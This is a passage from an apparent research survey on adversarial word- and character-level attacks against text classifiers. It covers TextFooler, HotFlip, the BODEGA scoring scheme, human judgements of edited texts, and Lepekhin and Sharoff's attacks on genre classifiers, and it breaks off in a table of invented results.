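The result is "You ought examine the brakes before every ride." The attack changed two of the eight words and used 14 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and five for the candidates. The sentence still reads as advice, but it is no longer grammatical, since "ought" needs "to". Both filters measure similarity, and neither checks whether the new word fits the sentence grammatically.

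Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. With the ranking, the attack reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT on sentences from film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same number of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### Other ways to find an edit

An attacker who can see the weights does not have to try every edit. Training uses the gradient of the loss *J* to adjust the weights, and *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) uses it to choose edits to the text. It estimates the effect on the loss of replacing the character *a* with *b* as the difference between two slopes, ∂*J*/∂*x<sub>b</sub>* − ∂*J*/∂*x<sub>a</sub>*, where *x<sub>a</sub>* and *x<sub>b</sub>* are the inputs that represent those characters at that position. One backward pass through the classifier gives this estimate for every possible swap.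 A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 single swaps, and trying each one would take a separate query.

HotFlip mainly changes spelling. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. Readers can easily understand the text despite such edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words, but only with close synonyms that were the same part of speech, and they did not replace stop words. With these restrictions, they could change the label by replacing one or two words in only 2% of the correctly classified sentences.

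BERT-Attack also ranks words by their effect on the classifier, but takes its replacements from a language model's predictions for that position. These words tend to fit the sentence, but they can change its content. For example, "tasty" and "bad" both fit in place of "good" in "the food was good".

One attack changes a text's topic by swapping its keywords. Lepekhin and Sharoff chose keywords for each genre by tf-idf, a score that is high for words that are frequent in some texts and rare in the rest. Their keywords for instructions included "tap", "device" and "screen". They then replaced a chosen share of a text's keywords with those of another genre, without trying to preserve the meaning.

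In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) use style transfer to rewrite whole sentences in another style while trying to keep their meaning. They report success rates that can exceed 90%. Such a rewrite can alter function words, sentence structure and formality together. They chose style because it is irrelevant to most classification tasks. Style is relevant to genre, however, so completely changing a text's style may also change its correct genre label.

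### How researchers score an attack

The basic measures are how often an attack succeeds, how much it changes and how many queries it needs. Jin and colleagues report these for TextFooler against fine-tuned BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each collection:

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
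| Film reviews, whole | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News, sorted by topic | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| News, real or fake | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

An attack's success rate depends on whether it includes texts that the classifier already got wrong. On the single sentences, TextFooler changed BERT's label from right to wrong for 74.5% of all texts, or 86.6% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly. TextFooler's published success rates exclude texts that were already misclassified, because the attack has no correct label to change.

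A high success rate is worth little if the edits wreck the text. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, therefore combine success and similarity in BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. Each edited text gets a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how close two sentences are in meaning. The character score is 1 − *d* / *m*, where *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and *m* is the length of the longer text. The overall result is the average over all texts, with failures counted as zero.

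In the brakes example, *d* is 12 and *m* is 47, so the character score is 0.74. If the pair's BLEURT score were 0.80, the BODEGA score would be about 0.60.

The next table shows results averaged over four classifiers that label news articles as partisan or not. DeepWordBug alters characters, and SCPN paraphrases the whole text.

| Attack | Labels changed | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
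|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |
| TextFooler | 77% | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 793 |
| DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 391 |
| SCPN | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 12 |

SCPN changed more labels than TextFooler but scored zero on BODEGA, because its output hardly resembled the original articles. The zero seems right here, but the character score would also penalise a faithful paraphrase that used different words. BODEGA therefore suits attacks that change a few words or letters, and would give good style transfer too low a score.

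### What people make of the edits

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge 100 edited review sentences. The judges' labels for the edited and original sentences agreed 92% of the time, and the edited sentences scored 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. Later studies used more specific questions and found much worse results.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that people call two long passages "similar" whenever only a few words differ, so they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", and a grammar checker found more errors than before in half of the edited texts. The researchers then tightened the filters until the average rating reached "agree". They added the grammar checker and raised the minimum word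 similarity to 0.9. They give the original minimum as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7. On the single review sentences, the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowd workers rate individual swaps in context. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above "somewhat agree" on whether they preserved the meaning. From such ratings the researchers estimated how many complete attacks are valid:

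P(valid) ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*(*i*) *q*<sup>i</sup>

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words, and *q* is the share of swaps that people accept. If *q* is 0.24, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance of being valid. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks, depending on the method, do not preserve meaning. Their standard is strict because one poor swap disqualifies a whole text, even if every reader would still label it correctly.

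Many of the poor swaps come from the candidate lists. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up candidates in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense. Of 30 neighbours in an embedding space like TextFooler's, an average of about 1.2 were synonyms, and only 0.2 were synonyms in the sense the text required. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend", but also "urge", which belongs to another sense. WordNet is incomplete, so some of the remaining candidates may be acceptable, but probably not most.

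In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured labels and meaning separately. They showed 378 people short reviews, some edited by one of nine attacks. Participants labelled each text positive or negative, said whether they thought a computer had altered it, and compared edited texts with their originals. BAE, like BERT-Attack, takes its candidates from BERT.

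| Texts | Labelled correctly | Thought to be altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| Edited by TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Edited by BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Edited by BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

These results largely reconcile the earlier ones. Readers can usually still tell that a review is negative after TextFooler has edited it, as Jin and colleagues found, but they notice the damage and don't think the meaning is intact. Participants did little better than guessing on texts edited by BAE, so the correct label may really have changed in many of its "successes". The study covered only sentiment and texts of up to 50 words. It also sampled lightly and heavily edited texts about equally, so the percentages may not hold for an attack's typical output.

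Human judgements also differ from automatic scores. BERT-Attack has a higher semantic score than TextFooler in BODEGA, but Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants preferred TextFooler on both label and meaning. The texts differed, but this is still a reason not to rely on an automatic score alone.

When a label depends on style, an edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" changes the correct label. Anyone checking an attack on a genre classifier therefore needs to ask readers what genre the edited text belongs to, as well as whether its meaning has changed.

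### Language models as writers and judges

Newer attacks use language models to write the edits, which avoids the crude word lists. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) does this for BODEGA's four tasks. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes a method that generates edits without querying the target classifier. Four people judged the label, meaning and naturalness of the results, and the paper reports that the edits preserve meaning well and read more naturally. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), several language models work together on edits meant to fool another language model that classifies from a prompt.

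Researchers now also use language models for some of the checking. *LBA* (2026) presents an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the label, not probabilities, and can make few queries. It used both GPT-4o and human raters to assess whether the edits worked by altering the meaning and whether they read fluently. Keeping the human raters is sensible because automatic checks can miss what people notice. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the edited texts, while a rule-based checker found errors in only 17.7%. A language model may do better, but that needs testing against people too.

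*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) suggests that language models now edit more carefully than people do. In the study, both rewrote personal stories to mislead a classifier that separates truthful from deceptive statements. Another 349 people then rated how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. The human edits were rated lower than the originals, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. They didn't need to discard any of the models' edits. But a three-sentence summary leaves out most of a story's details, so an edit could change many of them and still be rated realistic.

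## What happened when genre classifiers were attacked?

Only one published study appears to have attacked genre classifiers. In 2021, Lepekhin and Sharoff fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa to sort English and Russian web texts into ten genres, then tried to change the classifier's labels by swapping keywords and by running TextFooler. The keyword swaps mostly failed. TextFooler changed the labels of about a third of the English texts and half of the Russian ones. The true rates are probably higher, because the totals seem to include texts the classifier had already mislabelled.

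Lepekhin and Sharoff attacked texts from the two FTD corpora. Because a classifier may memorize its training texts, they split the training portion of each corpus into five parts, trained a classifier on four and attacked the texts in the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different part each time.

Most of the attacks were untargeted, meaning that they started from a correctly labelled text and aimed for any wrong label. Others were targeted, starting from a mislabelled text and aiming for the correct label.

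The standard TextFooler software had no synonym-based vectors for Russian, so the attacks used FastText vectors to find replacement words in both languages. FastText places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. A word's neighbours can therefore include related words that are not synonyms, such as "Yahoo" for "Google".

| Untargeted attack | English labels changed | Russian labels changed |
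|---|---|---|
| Swap 10% of keywords | 14 (1.1%) | 22 (1.5%) |
| Swap 50% of keywords | 31 (2.5%) | 44 (3.0%) |
| Swap all keywords | 196 (15.5%) | 148 (10.0%) |
| TextFooler, 15 candidates per word | 416 (32.9%) | 686 (47.4%) |
| TextFooler, 30 candidates | 438 (34.7%) | 718 (49.6%) |
| TextFooler, 50 candidates | 453 (35.8%) | 744 (51.4%) |
| TextFooler, 50 candidates, no sentence filter | 457 (36.2%) | 744 (51.4%) |

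Lepekhin and Sharoff had expected the keyword swaps to change more labels, because many of the keywords came from the topics of the training texts, such as "viagra" and "cialis" for Promotion and "disarmament" for News. But even with half the keywords replaced, at least 97% of the classifiers' labels stayed the same. Some of the keywords, such as "said" in Fiction and "shall" in Legal, also reflect style, so the swaps removed some evidence of style as well as topic.

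TextFooler tries many edits and checks the classifier's probabilities after each one, while a keyword swap is a single attempt without that feedback. The table therefore doesn't establish that topic words matter less than other words.

The sentence filter had almost no effect. With 50 candidates per word, lowering the minimum similarity from 0.84 to 0 let the attack succeed on four more English texts and no more Russian ones. Changing a single word probably seldom moves the sentence's vector far enough to fail the test. Whether the attack could change stop words also made little difference.

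In early trials, BERT-Attack was slower than TextFooler and changed fewer than 15% of the English labels, so Lepekhin and Sharoff dropped it. In the BODEGA results on partisan news, however, BERT-Attack did better than TextFooler.

### What share of the attackable texts changed label?

The paper does not give the totals behind its percentages, but one can work them out from the counts. The English figures for untargeted attacks fit a total of 1,264 texts. This is odd, since the paper lists only 1,184 English training texts. The Russian figures fit 1,447, which is the full number of Russian training texts. (The 10.0% for Russian keyword swaps seems to be a slip, as 148 out of 1,447 is 10.2%.)

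Since only correctly labelled texts were open to untargeted attack, dividing by all the texts makes the attack look weaker than it was.

The targeted attacks offer a possible correction. With 50 candidates per word, they fixed 254 English labels (37.2%) and 328 Russian labels (59.3%), which implies totals of 682 and 553. If those were all the texts that the classifiers had mislabelled, then 582 English and 894 Russian texts were open to untargeted attack, and TextFooler succeeded on 78% of those English texts and 83% of those Russian texts.

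This reading would explain the paper's remark that targeted attacks are considerably harder. The published percentages are slightly higher for targeted attacks, and only the corrected rates are higher for untargeted ones. However, Lepekhin and Sharoff may instead have been comparing the number of texts changed.

The reading also implies that the classifiers were right about only 46% of the English texts and 62% of the Russian ones, which seems too low. The same kind of classifier, trained on the whole English training portion, scored 74.7% on texts from entirely different sources. For Russian, *Estimating Confidence of Predictions of Individual Classifiers and Their Ensembles* (Lepekhin and Sharoff, 2022) reports 82% accuracy on held-out FTD texts, although the training data also included blog posts. The next table shows what the success rates would be if the attacked classifiers had matched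 these accuracies.

| TextFooler, 50 candidates per word | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Published success rate | 35.8% | 51.4% |
| If accuracy was 74.7% and 82% | About 48% | About 63% |
| If the targeted totals are all the errors | About 78% | About 83% |

Both corrections are inferences, and the paper does not show which is more accurate. Either way, the published rates are not comparable with TextFooler's 86.6% on film-review sentences, because that figure excludes texts the classifier had already misclassified.

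The choice also affects the comparison between languages. Lepekhin and Sharoff point out that their classifier did better on Russian, which left more Russian texts to attack. If the targeted totals are all the errors, accounting for this shrinks the gap between the languages from 16 points to 5. With the higher accuracies, the gap hardly changes.

### What the edits looked like

Changing one word was sometimes enough to change the label. In an appeal for members, about 100 words long, TextFooler replaced "this charity" with "that charity", and the label went from Promotion to Argument. An organisation is more likely to call itself "this charity", so the edit may have removed a faint sign of promotion. But the appeal still asked readers to "help us" and to donate to "our work", and few people would take it for an argument.

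Other edits damaged the grammar. Some advice on installing a poker program said that users "should also try" to have 100 MB of free disk space. TextFooler changed the quoted phrase to "need also trying", and the label changed from Instruction to Review.

Lepekhin and Sharoff judged the replacements convincing and thought that they preserved the meaning, though not always the grammar. They do not report asking other readers, either about the meaning or about the genre of the edited texts. Here are some of the most common English substitutions, with the number of times each occurred:

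| Genre | Substitutions |
|---|---|
| Argument | people → residents (14), have → be (13) |
| Fiction | had → has (12), will → wants (10) |
| Instruction | do → know (18), should → ought (10) |
| News | will → want (13), has → maintains (7) |
| Legal | be → have (22), shall → hereof (18) |
| Personal | life → lives (6), do → know (5) |
| Promotion | be → have (6), new → ny (5) |
| Academic | scattering → scatter (8), have → be (5) |
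| Information | system → integrator (4), number → numbering (4) |
| Review | google → yahoo (3), quality → dependability (2) |

Many of the replaced words are common verbs, and some swaps worked in both directions. In instructional texts, TextFooler changed "be" to "have" ten times and "have" to "be" ten times. Lepekhin and Sharoff conclude that such swaps have nothing to do with genre and that the model is unstable because small changes to a text can greatly change its output. The classifier may instead be reacting to broken grammar, which both swaps produce.

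They also say that the replaced words are usually not crucial for judging the genre. That is fair for "have" and "be", but "shall" is typical of legal texts and "should" of instructions. Changing "had" to "has" moves a story from the past into the present. At least some of the edits therefore removed real evidence of style.

### Why did some genres need more edits?

TextFooler had to change far more words in some genres than in others. The table gives the median number of words changed in successful attacks. It also gives the F1 for each genre in Russian of XLM-RoBERTa trained only on FTD texts, from Lepekhin and Sharoff's 2022 experiments.

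| Genre | Words changed, English | Words changed, Russian | F1, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 26 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Fiction | 19 | 12 | 0.69 |
| Personal | 18 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Instruction | 16.5 | 23.5 | 0.76 |
| Argument | 12 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Promotion | 12 | 25 | 0.94 |
| Academic | 11 | 18 | 0.88 |
| News | 10 | 21 | 0.94 |
| Information | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.66 |
| Review | 3 | 3.5 | 0.71 |

Lepekhin and Sharoff suggest that topical bias explains the English figures. In their view, Information and Review are easier to attack than Legal, Fiction and Personal because their training texts are more closely tied to particular topics. The English keywords fit this fairly well, including "Iran" and "mines" for Information and "Google" and "shoes" for Review. But the paper doesn't measure topical bias, and even Personal has "church" and "Congo" among its keywords.

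The Russian results fit less well. Personal texts needed only 6 changes, and Promotion, with 25, was the hardest genre to attack. Yet Russian Promotion seems to have a strong topical bias. When the 2022 classifier moved from FTD texts to posts from LiveJournal, a blogging platform, its F1 for Promotion fell from 0.94 to 0.26. Lepekhin and Sharoff attribute the drop partly to topic, since the FTD training texts included no advertisements for websites or internet services. Promotion is also much rarer on LiveJournal, which would lower F1 even if the topics stayed the same. Even so, Promotion's resistance to attack counts against their explanation of the attack results.

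Length, the number of training texts and the difficulty of the genre are other possible explanations. The next table gives the rank correlation between each of these and words changed, across the ten genres. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With only ten genres, a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

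| Compared with the median number of words changed | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Average text length | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Number of training texts | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| F1 for the genre | −0.12 (older network) | 0.84 |

Longer texts did not reliably need more edits. By Sharoff's counts, English academic texts in the corpus average about 2,700 words and promotional texts about 390, but they needed 11 and 12 edits respectively. XLM-RoBERTa processes at most 512 tokens, so much of a long text has no effect on the label. The number of training texts does not explain the differences between genres either. In English, Review was the easiest genre to attack and Legal the hardest, though they had similar numbers of training texts, only 48 and 56.

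For Russian, the difficulty of recognising a genre explains the number of edits much better. Genres that the classifier recognised well needed more edits, perhaps because their texts lie further from the boundary with another genre. In 2022, XLM-RoBERTa mislabelled 21% of the Russian Information texts as Argument, so many of the others may have needed only a few edits. Topic could still play a role, because it could make some genres easier to recognise.

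No F1 scores by genre have been published for XLM-RoBERTa on held-out English FTD texts. The −0.12 in the table relies on the precision and recall that Sharoff reports for an older recurrent network, which may have done poorly on different genres than XLM-RoBERTa, so the explanation may hold only for Russian.

The medians are also weak evidence. They cover only successful attacks, so a genre can look easy to attack if the attack failed on its most resistant texts. Some are based on few texts. For example, at the published success rate, TextFooler would have changed the labels of only about 17 English reviews. A better test would compare the number of edits with the classifier's initial probability for each text.

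### Attacks on author profiling

Lepekhin and Sharoff name *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała, 2021) as the study closest to their own. Emmery and colleagues attacked classifiers that predict from a person's tweets whether that person is male or female. They wanted to help people hide such information, but those people usually cannot query the classifier used on them. Emmery and colleagues therefore trained a substitute classifier, searched for edits that changed its prediction, and gave the edited text to the target classifier.

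The tests used 200 documents of up to 100 tweets each. The classifiers were simple linear models that counted words and short sequences of words, and one also counted strings of six characters. The table's first column of results is for an attacker who has the target's training data and type of model. In the second column, the attacker's substitute model differs from the target in both. Always guessing "male" would score 55%.

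| Attack | Accuracy, same data and model | Accuracy, different data and model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| TextFooler with its filters | 37.5% | 91.0% |
| TextFooler without filters | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| Words predicted by BERT, without filters | 0.0% | 42.0% |

With its filters on, TextFooler was effective against a classifier it could query but barely affected an unfamiliar one, so many of its edits must have exploited peculiarities of the classifier it queried. The genre attacks may have done the same. Lepekhin and Sharoff report results only for the classifier that guided each search, so they do not show whether "that charity" would also have misled any of their other four classifiers.

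Emmery and colleagues' results changed substantially when they removed both the part-of-speech filter and the sentence check. Lepekhin and Sharoff's genre results hardly changed, but their comparison varied only the sentence threshold, so the two findings are compatible.

People often noticed the unfiltered edits. Six raters judged short passages and recognised at least 95% of TextFooler's versions as altered, compared with 62% to 78% of those that used BERT. An edit that goes unnoticed can still change the meaning. In one passage, BERT turned "another job" into "another guy man", and all the raters who saw it thought the text was unaltered.

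Emmery and colleagues targeted content words because earlier research had found that these account for much of the accuracy of author profiling. A task that researchers describe as stylistic can therefore depend heavily on what people write about.

### Later attacks on related classifiers

As of 2026, no new attack on a genre or register classifier seems to have appeared since 2021. The results above come from one fairly small model, and it is unknown how often such edits would mislead the much larger models that can now label genres from a prompt.

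*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* covers detectors of propaganda and extremely partisan news, the later targets closest to genre classifiers. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) examines the share of words replaced and the changes in their parts of speech, an analysis that would be useful for genre too.

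The kind of word an attack replaces may depend on the task. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), edits to film reviews and news sorted by topic generally replaced proper nouns and abbreviations, while many of the edits in the genre study replaced common verbs. This difference would be expected if genre classifiers relied more on grammar, but it is only suggestive because the attacks and texts also differed.

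Recent work on style has concentrated on authorship verification, deciding whether two texts have the same author. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite texts to cause errors in a verification system. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time at hiding the real author and up to 78% at imitating another. Hiding is easier because the text only has to stop resembling the real author's work.

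Simple prompts seem to be less effective for imitation. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) used a range of prompts to make GPT-4o imitate particular authors, but most verification systems rejected the results. One neural system, AdHominem, was partly vulnerable. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that simply asking a language model to hide an author's identity noticeably reduced verification performance on average, though the effect varied widely by author.

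These success rates do not carry over to genre, because a model that rewrites a text to disguise its style could change the text's correct genre but not who wrote it.

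## What does a changed label prove about style and content?

When a one-word edit changes a genre label, the change does not prove that the classifier missed the text's style and learned something else, such as its topic. The edit may have removed a topic word, but it may also have removed a real sign of style, or the classifier may have been nearly undecided about the text before the edit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to compare different kinds of edits on the same texts.

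### Checking the argument step by step

The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the edited text still belongs to its old genre, that the edit left its style unchanged, and that a classifier relying on style would therefore have kept the label.

Some edits change the correct label, as Dyrmishi and colleagues found with attacks on reviews. Edits written by people can do this too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed a classifier's label about half the time, but other readers judged that only 58% of those successful edits kept the original sentiment. Both studies concern sentiment, and genre may be easier or harder to preserve.

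An edit can also change style in a way that most readers would hardly notice. In the charity appeal that TextFooler moved from Promotion to Argument, "this charity" became "that charity". Function words like these are standard markers of style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) follows a 1964 study by Mosteller and Wallace in treating nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs as mainly signs of topic, and determiners (here, "this" and "that"), pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs as signs of style. *Explaining variance in writers' use of demonstratives*, a corpus study of three written genres, found that genre was the main predictor of which of the two words a writer used. News reports favoured "that" and expository texts favoured "this". The choice therefore carries information about genre, although the study does not show that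 "that" points to Argument rather than Promotion.

Finally, a classifier that used only style could still change its label. Suppose it adds up the evidence from style cues, and the cues in an appeal total 6.1 for Promotion and 5.8 for Argument. The word "this" contributes 0.4 to the Promotion total. Replacing it with "that" lowers Promotion to 5.7, so the label changes to Argument. The word supplied only about a fifteenth of the evidence for Promotion, but the two totals were close enough for its removal to change the label.

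### Three explanations of a successful attack

The classifier may have relied on topic words. TextFooler replaced "nuclear" with "fissile" seven times in argumentative texts and "astronomy" with "ephemeris" twice in informational texts. If a classifier has linked nuclear politics with Argument, replacing "nuclear" with a rarer word may weaken that link. People usually mean this reliance on topic words when they say that an attack has exposed a shortcut.

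Alternatively, the classifier may have relied on style words that the edit altered. The attack on "this charity" fits this explanation best, since it changed one function word, touched no topic word and left the grammar intact. A changed label would then suggest that the classifier had learned something about style. However, style words and topic words are not completely separate. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. Wang argues that no feature is independent of topic by itself, because its independence also depends on how a system encodes and scores it and on which texts researchers test it on.

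The remaining explanation is general instability near the decision boundary, where two genres have equal probability. Almost any edit can push a text across the boundary if the text starts close enough to it. Lepekhin and Sharoff favour this explanation because some swaps worked in both directions.

Hauser and colleagues found evidence of instability in classifiers that sort news by topic and reviews by sentiment. They made eight copies of each text, replaced 40% of the words in each copy (other than stop words) with randomly chosen neighbours, and added up the classifier's scores. Even after retraining had made the classifiers more resistant, this procedure undid 70% to 92% of the attacks that still worked. If an attack had removed the main evidence for a label, further random changes should seldom bring the label back. However, some of the recovery may have happened simply because the random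 changes sometimes overwrite the attacker's words. And because "that" is a stop word, the procedure could not have replaced it in the charity appeal.

A typical successful attack changed several words, so more than one of these explanations can apply to the same attack. Some of the replaced words may have carried topic and some style, while other replacements may only have damaged the grammar.

### Why the worst edit says little about normal use

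An attack shows that some edit can change the label, but it doesn't show what the classifier normally relies on. Suppose each edit has a 0.2% chance of changing the label, independently of the others. A search that tries 500 edits will then find at least one that works in 63% of texts (1 − 0.998<sup>500</sup>). TextFooler searches more efficiently than this because it ranks the words.

Geometry adds to the difference between random and chosen changes. Suppose a text's vector lies at a distance *r* from a flat decision boundary in *d* dimensions. A move straight towards the boundary needs a length of *r*. A random move usually has only about 1/√*d* of its length in that direction, so it needs a length of about *r*√*d*. With the 768 dimensions of a base-sized model, that is 28 times as far. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a more general result for linear classifiers, in which an attacker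 can choose freely among only *m* randomly selected dimensions:

distance needed ≈ *r* × √(*d* / *m*)

An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change about 10 times the smallest possible one.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Random changes altered labels only after many attempts, and only when they were much larger than the smallest change deliberately chosen to alter the label. These results explain how a classifier can be stable in ordinary use and still fail under most attacks, but they do not give exact predictions for text, because text changes in discrete steps and genre classifiers are not linear.

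### Are the patterns that attacks exploit real?

The best argument for treating attacks as evidence about what a model has learned comes from research on images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers learn patterns that are genuinely predictive but fragile. Let *y* be +1 or −1 for two classes, and let *f*(*x*) measure a feature of the input *x*. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change *δ*:

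useful: E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ* > 0

robust: E[min<sub>δ</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ* > 0

A feature is fragile if it is useful for classification but not robust to small edits. The choice between "this" and "that" could be a fragile feature, because it helps to separate genres but changing one word reverses it.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues changed images almost invisibly until a classifier assigned each one a randomly chosen class. They then labelled each image with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The new training set looked mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained on it scored 63.3% on normal, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When all the images in a class were instead assigned the same wrong class, so that visible features pointed to the wrong answer, the score was still 43.7%. The tiny changes must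 have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned class.

Researchers could run the same experiment with genre. They would edit each text until a classifier assigned it a randomly chosen genre, train a new classifier on the edited texts with those labels, and test it on unedited texts. A score above chance would show that the edits had added real signs of genre. It would not show whether those signs were style or topic, because a topic shortcut is also a real pattern in the training data.

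Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can have other causes, and later work has tried to separate them:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that are bound up with meaningful ones from artefacts of a dataset. In genre classification, "this charity" might be a pattern of the first kind, while leftover menu text from one website would be an artefact.
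- Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, activating each of those by 0.1 shifts it by 0.5 in total. An edit could then change a genre label through words unrelated to either genre. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of such training, and only with an indirect measure of superposition.
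- Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts. A small network learned to reproduce 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and training against attacks made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. With fewer features to store, it needed less superposition. But Elimadi defined fragile features as weak ones in advance, and the network did not classify anything.

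Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer the most practical test for genre. They trained four more copies of an image classifier from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after an attack. They concluded that the attack had used features of the data if the average changed substantially, and called it a bug of the one trained model if the average hardly changed. Weak attacks included many bugs, while stronger ones mostly used features of the data. They also built attacks that did not transfer to other copies. After random crops, rotations and similar changes, about 86% of these images returned to their original label, while 95% of ordinary attacked images kept the attacker's label. Hauser and colleagues recovered many labels by changing words at random, which suggests that many attacks on text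 may also be bugs.

The five classifiers that Lepekhin and Sharoff trained would not give a fair version of this test, because each attacked text was in the training data of the other four, which may have memorised its correct label. New copies of the attacked classifier, trained on the same data as the original, would avoid this problem.

### Why do keyword swaps and topic shifts seem to disagree?

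Swapping half of a text's keywords left at least 97% of labels unchanged, which suggests that genre classifiers hardly depend on topic. But training RoBERTa-large on topics other than the test topics lowered its F1 by about 16 points, which suggests that they depend on topic heavily.

The results differ partly because the experiments changed different things. The keyword swaps altered the texts given to a classifier already trained on the same mix of topics. Roussinov and Sharoff instead changed the training set, so their 16 points include the loss from unfamiliar wording as well as from any topic shortcut. They also used a different model and different texts.

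The evidence for a topic is also spread over many words. Suppose a news report contains 40 words that suggest politics, each adding 0.1 to the evidence for News, and ten of them are on the keyword list. Swapping half of the keywords removes 0.5, while changing the report's topic completely removes all 4.0. The published results are consistent with this: swapping all the keywords instead of half changed about six times as many English labels. But some of those keywords indicate style, so topic may not explain the whole increase.

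The random swaps also mixed topics. Each replacement was a keyword from a randomly chosen genre, so the new words could come from as many as nine other genres and provide little evidence for any one of them. Some replacements barely changed the topic because the keyword lists overlap. "Committee" is a keyword for both News and Information, and Argument and News both have keywords from international politics.

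Most of the apparent conflict probably arises because the experiments differ and because topic is spread over many words. Mixed topics may also contribute, but nobody appears to have compared random swaps with swaps from a single genre. Either way, both results could be true of the same classifier.

### An experiment with four kinds of edit

A fairer test would make several kinds of edit to the same texts. Suppose researchers choose 200 texts that a classifier labels correctly and prepare four versions of each, with five changed words in every version:

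- **Random edit:** replace words without regard to topic or style.
- **Topic edit:** replace topic words with words from one other topic, and leave the function words and grammar alone.
- **Style edit:** change function words, tense or grammatical person, and leave the topic alone.
- **Optimised attack:** let a program such as TextFooler search for the five changes that do most to alter the label.

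Readers who do not know how the versions were made should first confirm that each still belongs to its original genre. If any version fails this check, the researchers replace the whole set, so that all four rates cover the same texts. The next table gives invented results.

| Edit | Labels changed | Rate | Rate minus random | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 of 200 | 6% | | |
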